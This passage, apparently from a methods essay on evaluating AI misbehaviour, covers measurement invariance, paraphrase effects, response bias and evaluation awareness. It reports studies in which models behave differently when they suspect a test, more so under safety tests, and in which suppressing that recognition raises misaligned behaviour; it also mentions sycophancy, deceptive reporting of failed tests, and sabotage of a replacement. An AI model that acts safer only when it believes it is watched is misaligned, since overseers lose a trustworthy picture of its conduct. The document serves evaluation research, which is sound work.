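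Some scoring methods are also much noisier than others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer, which a classifier scores. The verdicts changed on 25% of prompts in TruthfulQA, which scores answers by their similarity to reference answers. That much noise would hide moderate DIF. It could also create false DIF if one developer's usual phrasing keeps its models' answers close to the cut-off.

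### Inspecting the scenario

*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) points out that statistical screens can flag an item but can't explain what people did differently. Researchers who study computer-based exams look for the explanation in logs of each person's actions. Evaluators have a better record in the transcripts of AI agents. If developer B's models open a log file that developer A's never open, capability is a likely cause. If A's models refuse before starting the task, a refusal policy is more likely. If the models did much the same thing but received different verdicts, the difference may come from the judge.

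Evaluators can then test the explanation by experiment, which is much easier with AI models than with people. If A's models seem to refuse because the task mentions malware, the evaluator can remove the mention and rerun the same models. If the explanation is right, the DIF should disappear.

When a benchmark has many flagged items, it helps to look for what they have in common. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues mapped which models did unexpectedly well on which questions, then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on questions with particular correct answers. An evaluator comparing developers could similarly check whether the flagged scenarios share a feature, such as an impatient user. The map would be much less reliable with the few dozen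 models in most safety studies.

Chen and colleagues build a stand-in for the unmeasured variable η by combining features of people's action logs. They weight the features so that knowing a person's group improves the prediction as little as possible once the stand-in is in the formula. They applied the method to 13 problem-solving items from an international survey of adult skills.

This could easily go wrong with AI models. Chen and colleagues remark that logs generally don't reveal which group a person belongs to, but the style of a transcript may well reveal a model's developer. The stand-in could then indicate little more than which developer made the model, and the DIF would vanish without being explained. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing meaningful features in advance, such as whether the model opened the file, and checking whether they also predict misbehaviour among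 the models of a single developer.

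## Does rewording or reformatting a scenario change what it measures?

Removing the word "malware" from a scenario, or turning an open question into a multiple-choice one, strictly speaking creates a new scenario. If the new version shifts every model's score by a similar amount, it does little harm to comparisons between models, as long as all of them are tested on that version. But a version that shifts some models' scores more than others can change which model looks worse.

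### Percentage points and log-odds

Changes in percentage points don't reliably show whether a rewording shifted all models equally. In the response model, lowering a scenario's threshold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds of misbehaviour. Adding 1 to the log-odds (one logit) raises a rate of 10% to 23% and a rate of 40% to 64%. The rewording seems to have affected the second model almost twice as much (24 points against 13), although both moved by the same amount on the disposition scale. Equal changes in percentage points can also hide unequal shifts. A rise of five points is 1.3 logits for a model that starts at 2%, but only 0.2 for one that starts at 50%.

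A reversal doesn't depend on the unit. In this invented example, the average shift is 1 logit in both reworded versions:

| | Original | Reworded, equal shifts | Reworded, unequal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| Model B | 40% | 64% | 40% |

In the last column, A has moved by 2 logits and B hasn't moved, so A now misbehaves more often than B. As with the reversal between V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, no change of threshold can explain this if each model has a single θ.

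### A design that separates the effects

Suppose that every model answers every scenario in several versions. With all discriminations set to 1 for simplicity, the response model becomes

log-odds = θ_m − b_s + f_k + u_mk + v_sk

where m is the model, s the scenario and k the version. The three new terms work like those in the earlier response model for languages, and are all zero for the original wording.

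- f_k is the average shift that version k causes.
- u_mk is how much further model m shifts than the average model.
- v_sk is how much further scenario s shifts than the average scenario, which is DIF between versions.

In the table, f is 1 in both reworded versions. The value of u is 0 for both A and B when the shifts are equal, and +1 for A and −1 for B when they are unequal.

If only f differs from zero, an evaluator can compare any models that took the same version, and can convert scores between versions by subtracting f. As with impact and DIF, the evaluator can't tell from the data whether the models or the scenarios changed, but this doesn't matter for ranking the models. If v is large, the amount to subtract depends on which scenarios are in the suite. If u is large, a ranking holds only for the version that produced it. A milder problem occurs when one version discriminates better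 than another. Then u rises or falls steadily with θ, and the gaps between models stretch or shrink without the order changing.

The term f makes sense only if version k follows the same rule in every scenario, such as "put the request before the background" or "write it as a formal email". If the versions are free paraphrases, the third version of one scenario has no consistent relation to the third version of another, so the analyst should treat paraphrases as random draws within each scenario and estimate how much each model's answers vary between them. Each model should also answer each version several times, because with only one answer per version the analyst can't tell whether a model reacted to the wording or answered differently by chance.

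Paraphrases don't count as extra scenarios. Five versions of 50 scenarios give 250 answers per model, but a model that covers up a failed tool call in one version will probably do so in the other four. If answers to versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.6, then by the formula used earlier for related models, the 250 answers carry as much information as 250/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 74, independent ones. Confidence intervals that treat all 250 as independent would be little more than half as wide as they should be. A factor analysis that treats the versions as separate items may also find a "factor" that is only one scenario repeated five times. To avoid both problems, analysts can average over versions before looking for factors, and resample whole scenarios, with all their versions, when calculating intervals.

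### Checking that a paraphrase is equivalent

Rewording a scenario can easily change the situation it describes. For example, an agent's tests might have failed, and its instructions might allow it to report the failure or ask for more time. A smoother version might replace those options with a statement that the report is due at six. If models deceive more often in the second version, the likely reason is that they are no longer told they can do either.

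To catch such changes, the evaluator can list what each scenario fixes: who could be harmed and how badly, which actions the model may take, what information it has and what it could gain. Somebody who hasn't seen the original then fills in the same list from the paraphrase alone. This has to happen before any model is run, because an evaluator who discards paraphrases that models responded to differently will find invariance even if there is none.

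With agents, the wording also includes tool descriptions and tool results. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two groups of tools appear either as complementary feeds or as competing providers. Its designers applied each framing consistently across tool descriptions, instruction files and results, and scanned every user message for words that could reveal which group was reliable.

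Human answers can provide a baseline for how much a paraphrase should change a model's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to rephrase questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and two researchers adjusted the results by hand. The study then gave the original and rephrased versions to 150 people in the United States. Most of the 13 models tested gave the same answer to both versions about as often as people did. The study measured questionnaire answers rather than misbehaviour, but the method would work for scenarios too. If human readers also judge two versions of a scenario differently, the evaluator should suspect that the paraphrase changed the scenario before concluding that the models are inconsistent.

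Even careful paraphrasing can change a model's score. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that test whether a model can tell when it is under developer oversight. For each question, a judge model picked the best of three neutral paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others. The questions measure recognition of oversight, so the result may not carry over to measures of misbehaviour, but it is the kind of model-by-framing effect that u represents.

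### Equivalence margins

A non-significant difference between two versions is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two versions. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to specify in advance the largest difference that wouldn't affect the decision at hand (the margin), and then show that the data rule out a larger one. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

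*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives an example of each case. One comparison tested ReAct, a scaffold (software wrapped around a model) that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. ReAct lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points. The change was statistically significant, but its 90% interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3, well inside the paper's margin of ±2 points, so the two conditions count as equivalent. In another comparison, models scored 1.0 point lower on factual questions about AI when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice. This difference wasn't significant, but with only ten questions the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so the effect could still be large in either direction.

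The ReAct result is about the average change, f. Individual models' scores changed by between −2.8 points (Mistral Large 2) and +2.4 points (Llama 4). An evaluator would also need to test each model's u against a margin before using scores with and without ReAct interchangeably to rank models.

Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If a model misbehaves 30% of the time, the margin is ±5 points and the rewording has no effect, the evaluator needs about 1,400 independent answers to each version for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Using the same scenarios in both versions reduces that number. Rare misbehaviour also needs a different sort of margin. Around Gringras's baseline of 76%, two points is about 0.1 logits, but a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the rate and is 0.7 logits.

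### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Gringras's main study tested six models on four benchmarks: social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored evaluations. A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five of the models. With the open-ended versions, the models scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a knowledge test.

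For sycophancy, the change of format also reordered the models. The percentages below are rates of non-sycophantic answers, and the last column converts the published rates to log-odds:

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Shift in points | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | +0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | +1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | +0.69 |
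| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | +1.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | +0.85 |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model in one format, and Opus is the least sycophantic in the other. Their shifts between formats differ by 1.3 logits. If we count each of the 70 questions once and ignore the pairing between formats, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0.3 to 2.3. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. DeepSeek shifted more than Llama 4 in points but less in logits.

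The unit also matters when comparing benchmarks. Gringras ranks properties by how stable their measurements are, and describes sycophancy as the least stable partly because it has the largest format gap in percentage points. In logits, however, the bias benchmark has a larger gap. Its pooled rate went from 94.3% to 99.2%, a change of about 2.0 logits, compared with 0.8 for sycophancy. The bias figure is imprecise because it depends on five failures in 600 open-ended answers, but it is enough to doubt the ranking.

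Gringras stresses that the formats also differed in scoring. Software extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and aren't evidence that the models' underlying safety changed. A judge that rewarded hedging, for example, would favour models that hedge. Hedging doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap on the bias benchmark, because the gap was larger (8.2 points) on questions where the passage contained a definite answer. For sycophancy, nobody has separated the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring. An evaluator could do so by asking models to justify their multiple-choice answers in a sentence or two, then having the same judge score those justifications and the open-ended answers.

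The choice of scorer can create effects. Gringras rescored refusals with a keyword classifier instead of a judge, and relying on the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Scaffolds that change the question

Of the three scaffolds, only map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate by much, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce asks the model to split a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the same model (a "worker"), and has a final call combine the results. The final call receives the full question and its answer options, but the workers almost never do. In a sample of 423 worker prompts, Gringras found signs of answer options in eight.

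With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same questions. The pooled score hid these opposite changes because it rose by only 0.4 points, which wasn't significant.

Part of map-reduce's effect comes from hiding the answer options from the workers. When Gringras gave the options back on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. He didn't run this variant on sycophancy, where the format results fit this explanation less well. Opus became much less sycophantic when the questions were open-ended, so if map-reduce merely turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, Opus's score should have gone up. Splitting the question may also have another effect, such as separating the user's stated opinion from the request for an answer.

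Gringras also reports a generalizability analysis of these data, which belongs with the question of whether dispositions are stable traits.

### Instructions and option symbols

Changes that seem trivial can have larger effects than a paraphrase. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), each under five personas. They wrote or collected five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). Combining these versions across the five personas gave 3,125 prompts per item.

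One study compared pairs of prompts by measuring how far the probabilities of the five answers would have to move along the scale for one prompt's answers to match the other's. On the Big Five Inventory, supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved answers further than rewording the persona or the item. Even among the 14-billion-parameter models, these four kinds of change together explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did.

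That last comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets one source of variation, the personas, against the sum of four others. Some of the versions also aren't equivalent. For example, one persona "sometimes" procrastinates on financial reviews, but a rewritten description says she has financial struggles and faces economic pressure. Schwager and colleagues reply that disputes about meaning are most likely over the persona and item wordings, which changed answers least. They consider the instructions equivalent almost by definition, but that seems too strong. One instruction tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, and another includes an example about liking to spend time with others, which could easily prime an answer about extraversion. The option symbols provide the clearest test because they have no meaning of their own.

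Jung and colleagues found a similar contrast. Models coped fairly well with rephrased items, but often changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. (A preference for certain options can bias a whole test, which is a separate problem.)

These findings come mostly from small models answering questionnaires, and they may not apply to the largest models acting as agents. Evaluators still have reason to worry more about templates than about paraphrases. The effect of a paraphrase varies from scenario to scenario, so some of it averages out over a large suite. An instruction or answer format is usually the same in every scenario, so adding scenarios doesn't remove its effect on a particular model.

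Schwager and colleagues varied personas within each model and estimated only the separate effect of each component, so their results don't show whether rewording changes how models rank. An evaluator could test this by using the same design with different models in place of the personas.

### When a scenario looks like a test

A scenario can also contain signs that it is a test, such as implausibly convenient evidence of wrongdoing. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize these signs evaluation awareness. In terms of invariance, the signs are another kind of framing, but they are awkward to handle because the evaluator doesn't fully control them and models differ in how well they detect them.

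*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked them to tell which were which. The models' AUROC (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families tested, the newest model scored highest. The benchmark measures how well models recognize evaluations when asked, but not whether they notice them unprompted or act on what they notice.

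Some of this ability may amount to recognizing a format. Nayan and colleagues used prompts from both evaluations and real use, with benchmark-style and casual formats for each. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts. It labelled most benchmark-style prompts as tests, including those from real use. Changing a scenario to multiple choice may also signal to such a model that it is being tested.

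To see whether such signals change behaviour, Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and ran them on 35 open-weight models. Without any framing, models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so the models may have been responding to any hint that the answer had consequences rather than to observation in particular. A study of test recognition therefore needs at least three versions of each scenario: one with a test cue, one with an equally prominent cue that the situation is real, and one with neither.

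Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed average compliance across models, but it raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2 7B. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant changes among 140 combinations of model and framing when they used a language model as judge, but only one when they used a keyword classifier.

A model's response may also depend on what it infers is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they most often led it to mention being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible capability test, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible safety test. These figures are correlational, and more blatantly harmful prompts may cause both suspicion and refusal. Among responses to the same prompt, however,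 compliance was still 32 percentage points higher when the reasoning mentioned a possible capability test than when it mentioned a possible safety test.

They also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning. Which sentence they inserted changed compliance, by 21.9 points in the main comparison. This is good evidence that such thoughts affect behaviour, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind of suspicion raised compliance, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

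Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition of a test by shifting its internal activations away from a pattern associated with being tested. Anthropic did this with one of its models and reported a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model then misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without the intervention, though less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Sonnet 4.5.

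The effect isn't universal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing recognition didn't raise self-preservation in either of the steered models. A model that recognises a simulation could even score worse, if it decides that its actions have no real consequences. So an evaluator can't correct for recognition by assuming that every score is too favourable.

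Checking models' reasoning for remarks about tests is useful, but a lack of remarks doesn't show that a model failed to recognize a test. In the set-shifting study, an automated search found no mention of a test in 35,095 pieces of DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open-weight models distinguished tests from real conversations internally, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of this. How test-like a prompt appeared in a model's internal representations was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

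Evaluators also can't solve the problem by telling the model that it is in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%.

### Artificial and realistic suites

If some models recognize tests more often than others, an artificial suite can rank them in the opposite order from a realistic one, even if all models react to recognizing a test in the same way. Suppose model A misbehaves in 50% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and model B in 38%. When either model recognizes a test, its log-odds of misbehaving fall by 2, which lowers the rate to 12% for A and 8% for B. If A recognizes 80% of the scenarios in an artificial suite and B recognizes 20%, A will misbehave in 20% of the suite's scenarios and B in 32%, so A looks safer. On a realistic suite that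 neither model recognizes as a test, A will misbehave more often than B, at 50% compared with 38%.

If every scenario in the artificial suite looks equally like a test, DIF tests won't detect the problem, just as they don't detect a refusal policy that affects all scenarios equally. Adding more scenarios of the same kind won't help.

How much it helps to make scenarios more realistic depends on which part of the scenario reveals that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the environment, such as an unconvincing file system, from recognition caused by the task itself. Better engineering can fix the environment. The task is harder to fix, because many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious. *Toward Dealing with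 Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this concern. In its scenarios about misbehaving agents, recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

The UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff's coding work with Claude to use as real tasks in a real environment. An evaluator could estimate u for the environment by putting the same tasks into the test environment and measuring how each model's behaviour changes. But u for the task can't be estimated this way, because nobody has a record of ordinary deployment in which a model had a real opportunity to sabotage its own replacement.

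## Can answering habits be mistaken for a disposition?

If the dishonest option always comes last in a list, a model that tends to choose the last option will look dishonest. Psychometricians call this habit of answering in one direction, whatever the question asks, a response bias. Psychologists have long written questionnaires that expose response bias, and applying the same technique to language models has cast doubt on most of the personality profiles researchers have reported for them.

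### Separating a trait from a response bias

Questionnaires expose response bias by asking about the same trait in both directions. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so that item is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person accepts the first statement and rejects the second, while someone who agrees out of habit accepts both.

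Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a response model. The answer to an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + B + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's trait on that scale, B is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, so it flips the effect of the trait but leaves the bias alone. Averaging over many items of each kind removes most of the noise:

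forward mean = θ + B

reverse mean = 2m − θ + B

Half the difference between the two means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean)/2

B = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8. Its trait score is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and its bias is 4.0 − 3 = +1.0. The model is close to the middle on neuroticism, but its answers are one point too high on every item. It would score 4.2 and look anxious if the questionnaire had only forward items, but would score 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and look calm if it had only reverse items.

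Using equal numbers of both kinds cancels the bias in the average score, but the score can still mislead. A model that answers 5 to everything has B = 2 and θ = 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that this score makes the model look like an ordinary person, because average human scores on the five traits of one well-known questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66.

The two means also show whether trait or bias explains more of the differences within a group of models. If the models differ only in θ, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means, and the correlation is −1. If they differ only in B, both means rise together and the correlation is +1. For mixtures,

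Cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = Cov(θ + B, B − θ) = Var(B) − Var(θ)

The correlation is therefore negative when the models differ more in the trait, and positive when they differ more in bias. This holds even if trait and bias are themselves correlated, because the cross terms cancel. If they are uncorrelated, each mean has variance Var(θ) + Var(B), and the correlation ρ is

ρ = (Var(B) − Var(θ)) / (Var(B) + Var(θ))

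Rearranging gives bias's share of the variation, (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.68, for example, means that bias accounts for 84%.

### Fifty-six models on 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also gave the models 24 measures of risk preference, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries, for a total of 29 instruments if each Big Five trait is counted separately. Forty-six models had open weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary models available in spring 2026. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk.

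Among people, average answers to forward and reverse items correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, while among models they correlated between +0.61 and +0.81. Bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but without them bias still accounted for about 78–87% of the variation between models. Restricting the analysis to reverse items without negations changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so the result isn't due to models misreading negations either.

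A share of 81–90% can reflect a large bias, small differences between models in the trait, or both. Both seem to be true here, since the open-weight models had larger biases than people and nearly all of the models had trait estimates close to the midpoint.

More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among the open-weight models, the size of the bias fell only slightly with parameter count (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, none significant). The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because they include only ten proprietary models.

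Response bias can also make an instrument look reliable. When every item is forward-keyed, a bias pushes all the answers the same way, so they correlate as they would if the items measured the same trait. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, alpha was around zero and sometimes negative. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the order of the options or showed the model its earlier answers.

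An evaluator can therefore manufacture a profile by choosing the mix of forward and reverse items. If *p* is the proportion of reverse items, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2*p*)B, so the model in the worked example could score anywhere from 2.2 to 4.2. When Meyer and colleagues computed each model's profile from forward items only and then from reverse items only, the two often disagreed widely. Their index of average bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones, and even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had clearly unstable profiles. Anyone comparing two published profiles should therefore first check how many items each instrument reversed.

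The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, whereas training models to please users might be expected to make them agree too much. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument but less stable between questionnaires and tasks. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, but nobody has tested this. It should expose a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but might not expose a preference for the word "agree", which would move with the scale.

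Models differ in more than their biases. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on 14 properties, such as morality and emotional tone. After removing the ratings that models share and each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, they found that between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance still came from particular models rating particular words differently. But these differences don't necessarily reflect a broad trait.

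### Human personality questionnaires

Earlier studies found that human personality questionnaires lose their factor structure when language models answer them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured how far models agreed with opposite statements, using a quantity equal to 2B. It was near zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When the models took on many different personas, their answers didn't separate into the five factors found in human answers.

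*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models with answers from 365 people. Fitting the standard six-factor structure for one questionnaire gave impossible correlations (above 1) for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. The structure also fit the human answers poorly (CFI of 0.75), so not all of the failure is specific to language models.

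Both studies drew many respondents from a single model by changing its persona or sampling temperature, so they could have missed a trait that varies only between models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested for such traits more directly by treating 244 models from 49 families as the respondents, using a questionnaire they had reworded for language models. Differences between models still accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

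Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, were more optimistic, at least about larger models trained to follow instructions. They argued that they didn't need to check the factor structure as long as scores were reliable, agreed with other tests of the same trait and predicted relevant behaviour. That standard is reasonable, but response bias can satisfy the first two conditions. If models show the same bias on two tests made up mostly of forward items, the tests will agree with each other and each will look reliable. Scores that reflect only this bias are much less likely to predict behaviour.

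### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

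The questionnaire may be the reason self-reports don't match behaviour. Broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20, and many items ask about parties or moods that a language model doesn't have. To test this explanation, Contreras wrote items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unnecessary disclaimers. He then compared 25 models' answers with 2,500 samples of their behaviour. People rated 300 of the samples, and a panel of language-model judges rated all of them.

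Unreliable human ratings explain little of the low average correlation of 0.09 between self-description and human ratings. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, and they correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.51 on average. The clearest example is guardedness, which is how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses. People rated it more consistently than any other trait, yet their ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

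Response bias probably isn't the whole explanation for this gap, because Contreras reversed about half of the agree-or-disagree items. But he kept only 100 of the 240 for the final scales, which may have left some scales with uneven numbers of reversed and unreversed items. Models' self-descriptions also seem to depend on how the question is asked. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and offer four possible actions, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendency (the average correlation was −0.07).

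An evaluator who checks a questionnaire only against language-model judges might conclude that it works even when its scores match people's ratings poorly. Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

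A model's answers predict its behaviour better when the questions are about that specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026) replaced questions about broad traits with questions about a specific task, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested 11 models, each under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks, similar to findings in people. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing under the same conditions.

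Much of this agreement depended on the model being able to see its earlier answers:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game (risk) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, asking the questions seems to have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Models described themselves fairly consistently in both settings, but their levels of sycophancy in the two settings were unrelated. On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes stereotyped more in both settings. The honesty result is more encouraging, though "honesty" here means giving well-calibrated and consistent statements of confidence, which is not the same as not deceiving people. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable but didn't restore the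 link to behaviour.

These correlations are calculated within each model, across its 54 conditions. They show whether a model behaves differently when it describes itself differently, not whether a model that claims to be more honest than others is more honest. In the same conversation, the correlation averaged +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a higher score predicts more of a behaviour in one model and less of it in another, the score can't be used to rank the two models.

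### Refusal as an answering habit

Measuring behaviour directly avoids relying on what models say about themselves, but it doesn't avoid response bias. Meyer and colleagues found this bias in their behavioural tasks as well as their questionnaires. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to favour risk. A multiple-choice misbehaviour suite has the same weakness if the safe option is always in the same place, but varying its position is an easy fix.

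Refusal is harder to deal with because, in a suite of only harmful requests, refusing is always the safe response. Such a suite resembles a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Scores will also correlate across scenarios, because a general readiness to refuse affects them all. This may also have contributed to the high alpha that Petrova and Burden reported.

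Evaluators can separate the two by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that looks like it. A request for help killing a person could go with one for help killing a frozen computer process. In this invented example, the last column is the log-odds of refusing harmful requests minus the log-odds of refusing harmless ones:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference in log-odds |
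|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 2.5 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 5.1 |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0 |

C looks safest and B least safe when only harmful requests are counted. The order reverses in the difference column because B distinguishes best between harmful and harmless requests, while C doesn't distinguish between them at all.

The comparison requires a sound measure of refusal. Contreras tried counting typical refusal phrases, but people tended to rate the models with higher counts as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so he didn't use the count as evidence.

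### Where harmless requests differ from reverse-keyed items

A harmless request isn't a true reverse-keyed item, because a model's reluctance to cause harm shouldn't affect its response. Neuroticism, by contrast, makes a person less likely to agree with the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool". If θ is the model's reluctance to cause harm and B is its general readiness to refuse, the log-odds of refusal depend on θ + B for harmful requests and on B alone for harmless ones. When θ and B are uncorrelated, the covariance between the two log-odds is Var(B), which can't be negative. The sign of the correlation therefore doesn't show whether θ or B varies more.

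Under these assumptions, the square of the correlation is the share of the variation on harmful requests that comes from B, a general readiness to refuse. OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal benchmark that loads negatively on refusal strictness, implies correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 between refusing harmless-looking requests and refusing harmful ones. B would then account for roughly 45–59% of the variation between models on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The estimate is rough, partly because OR-Bench-Hard's requests were not written to pair with the other benchmarks' prompts.

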